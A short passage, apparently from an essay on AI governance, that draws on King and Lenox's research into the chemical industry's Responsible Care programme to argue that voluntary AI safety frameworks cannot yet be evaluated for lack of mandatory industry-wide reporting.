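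King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by his business school, Tuck, that effective programmes rely on campaigners' power or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have outsiders check compliance. He also cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to improve. King and Lenox could make their criticism because the law required large plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI researchers have no comparable record covering all developers, so nobody can yet repeat the study for safety frameworks.
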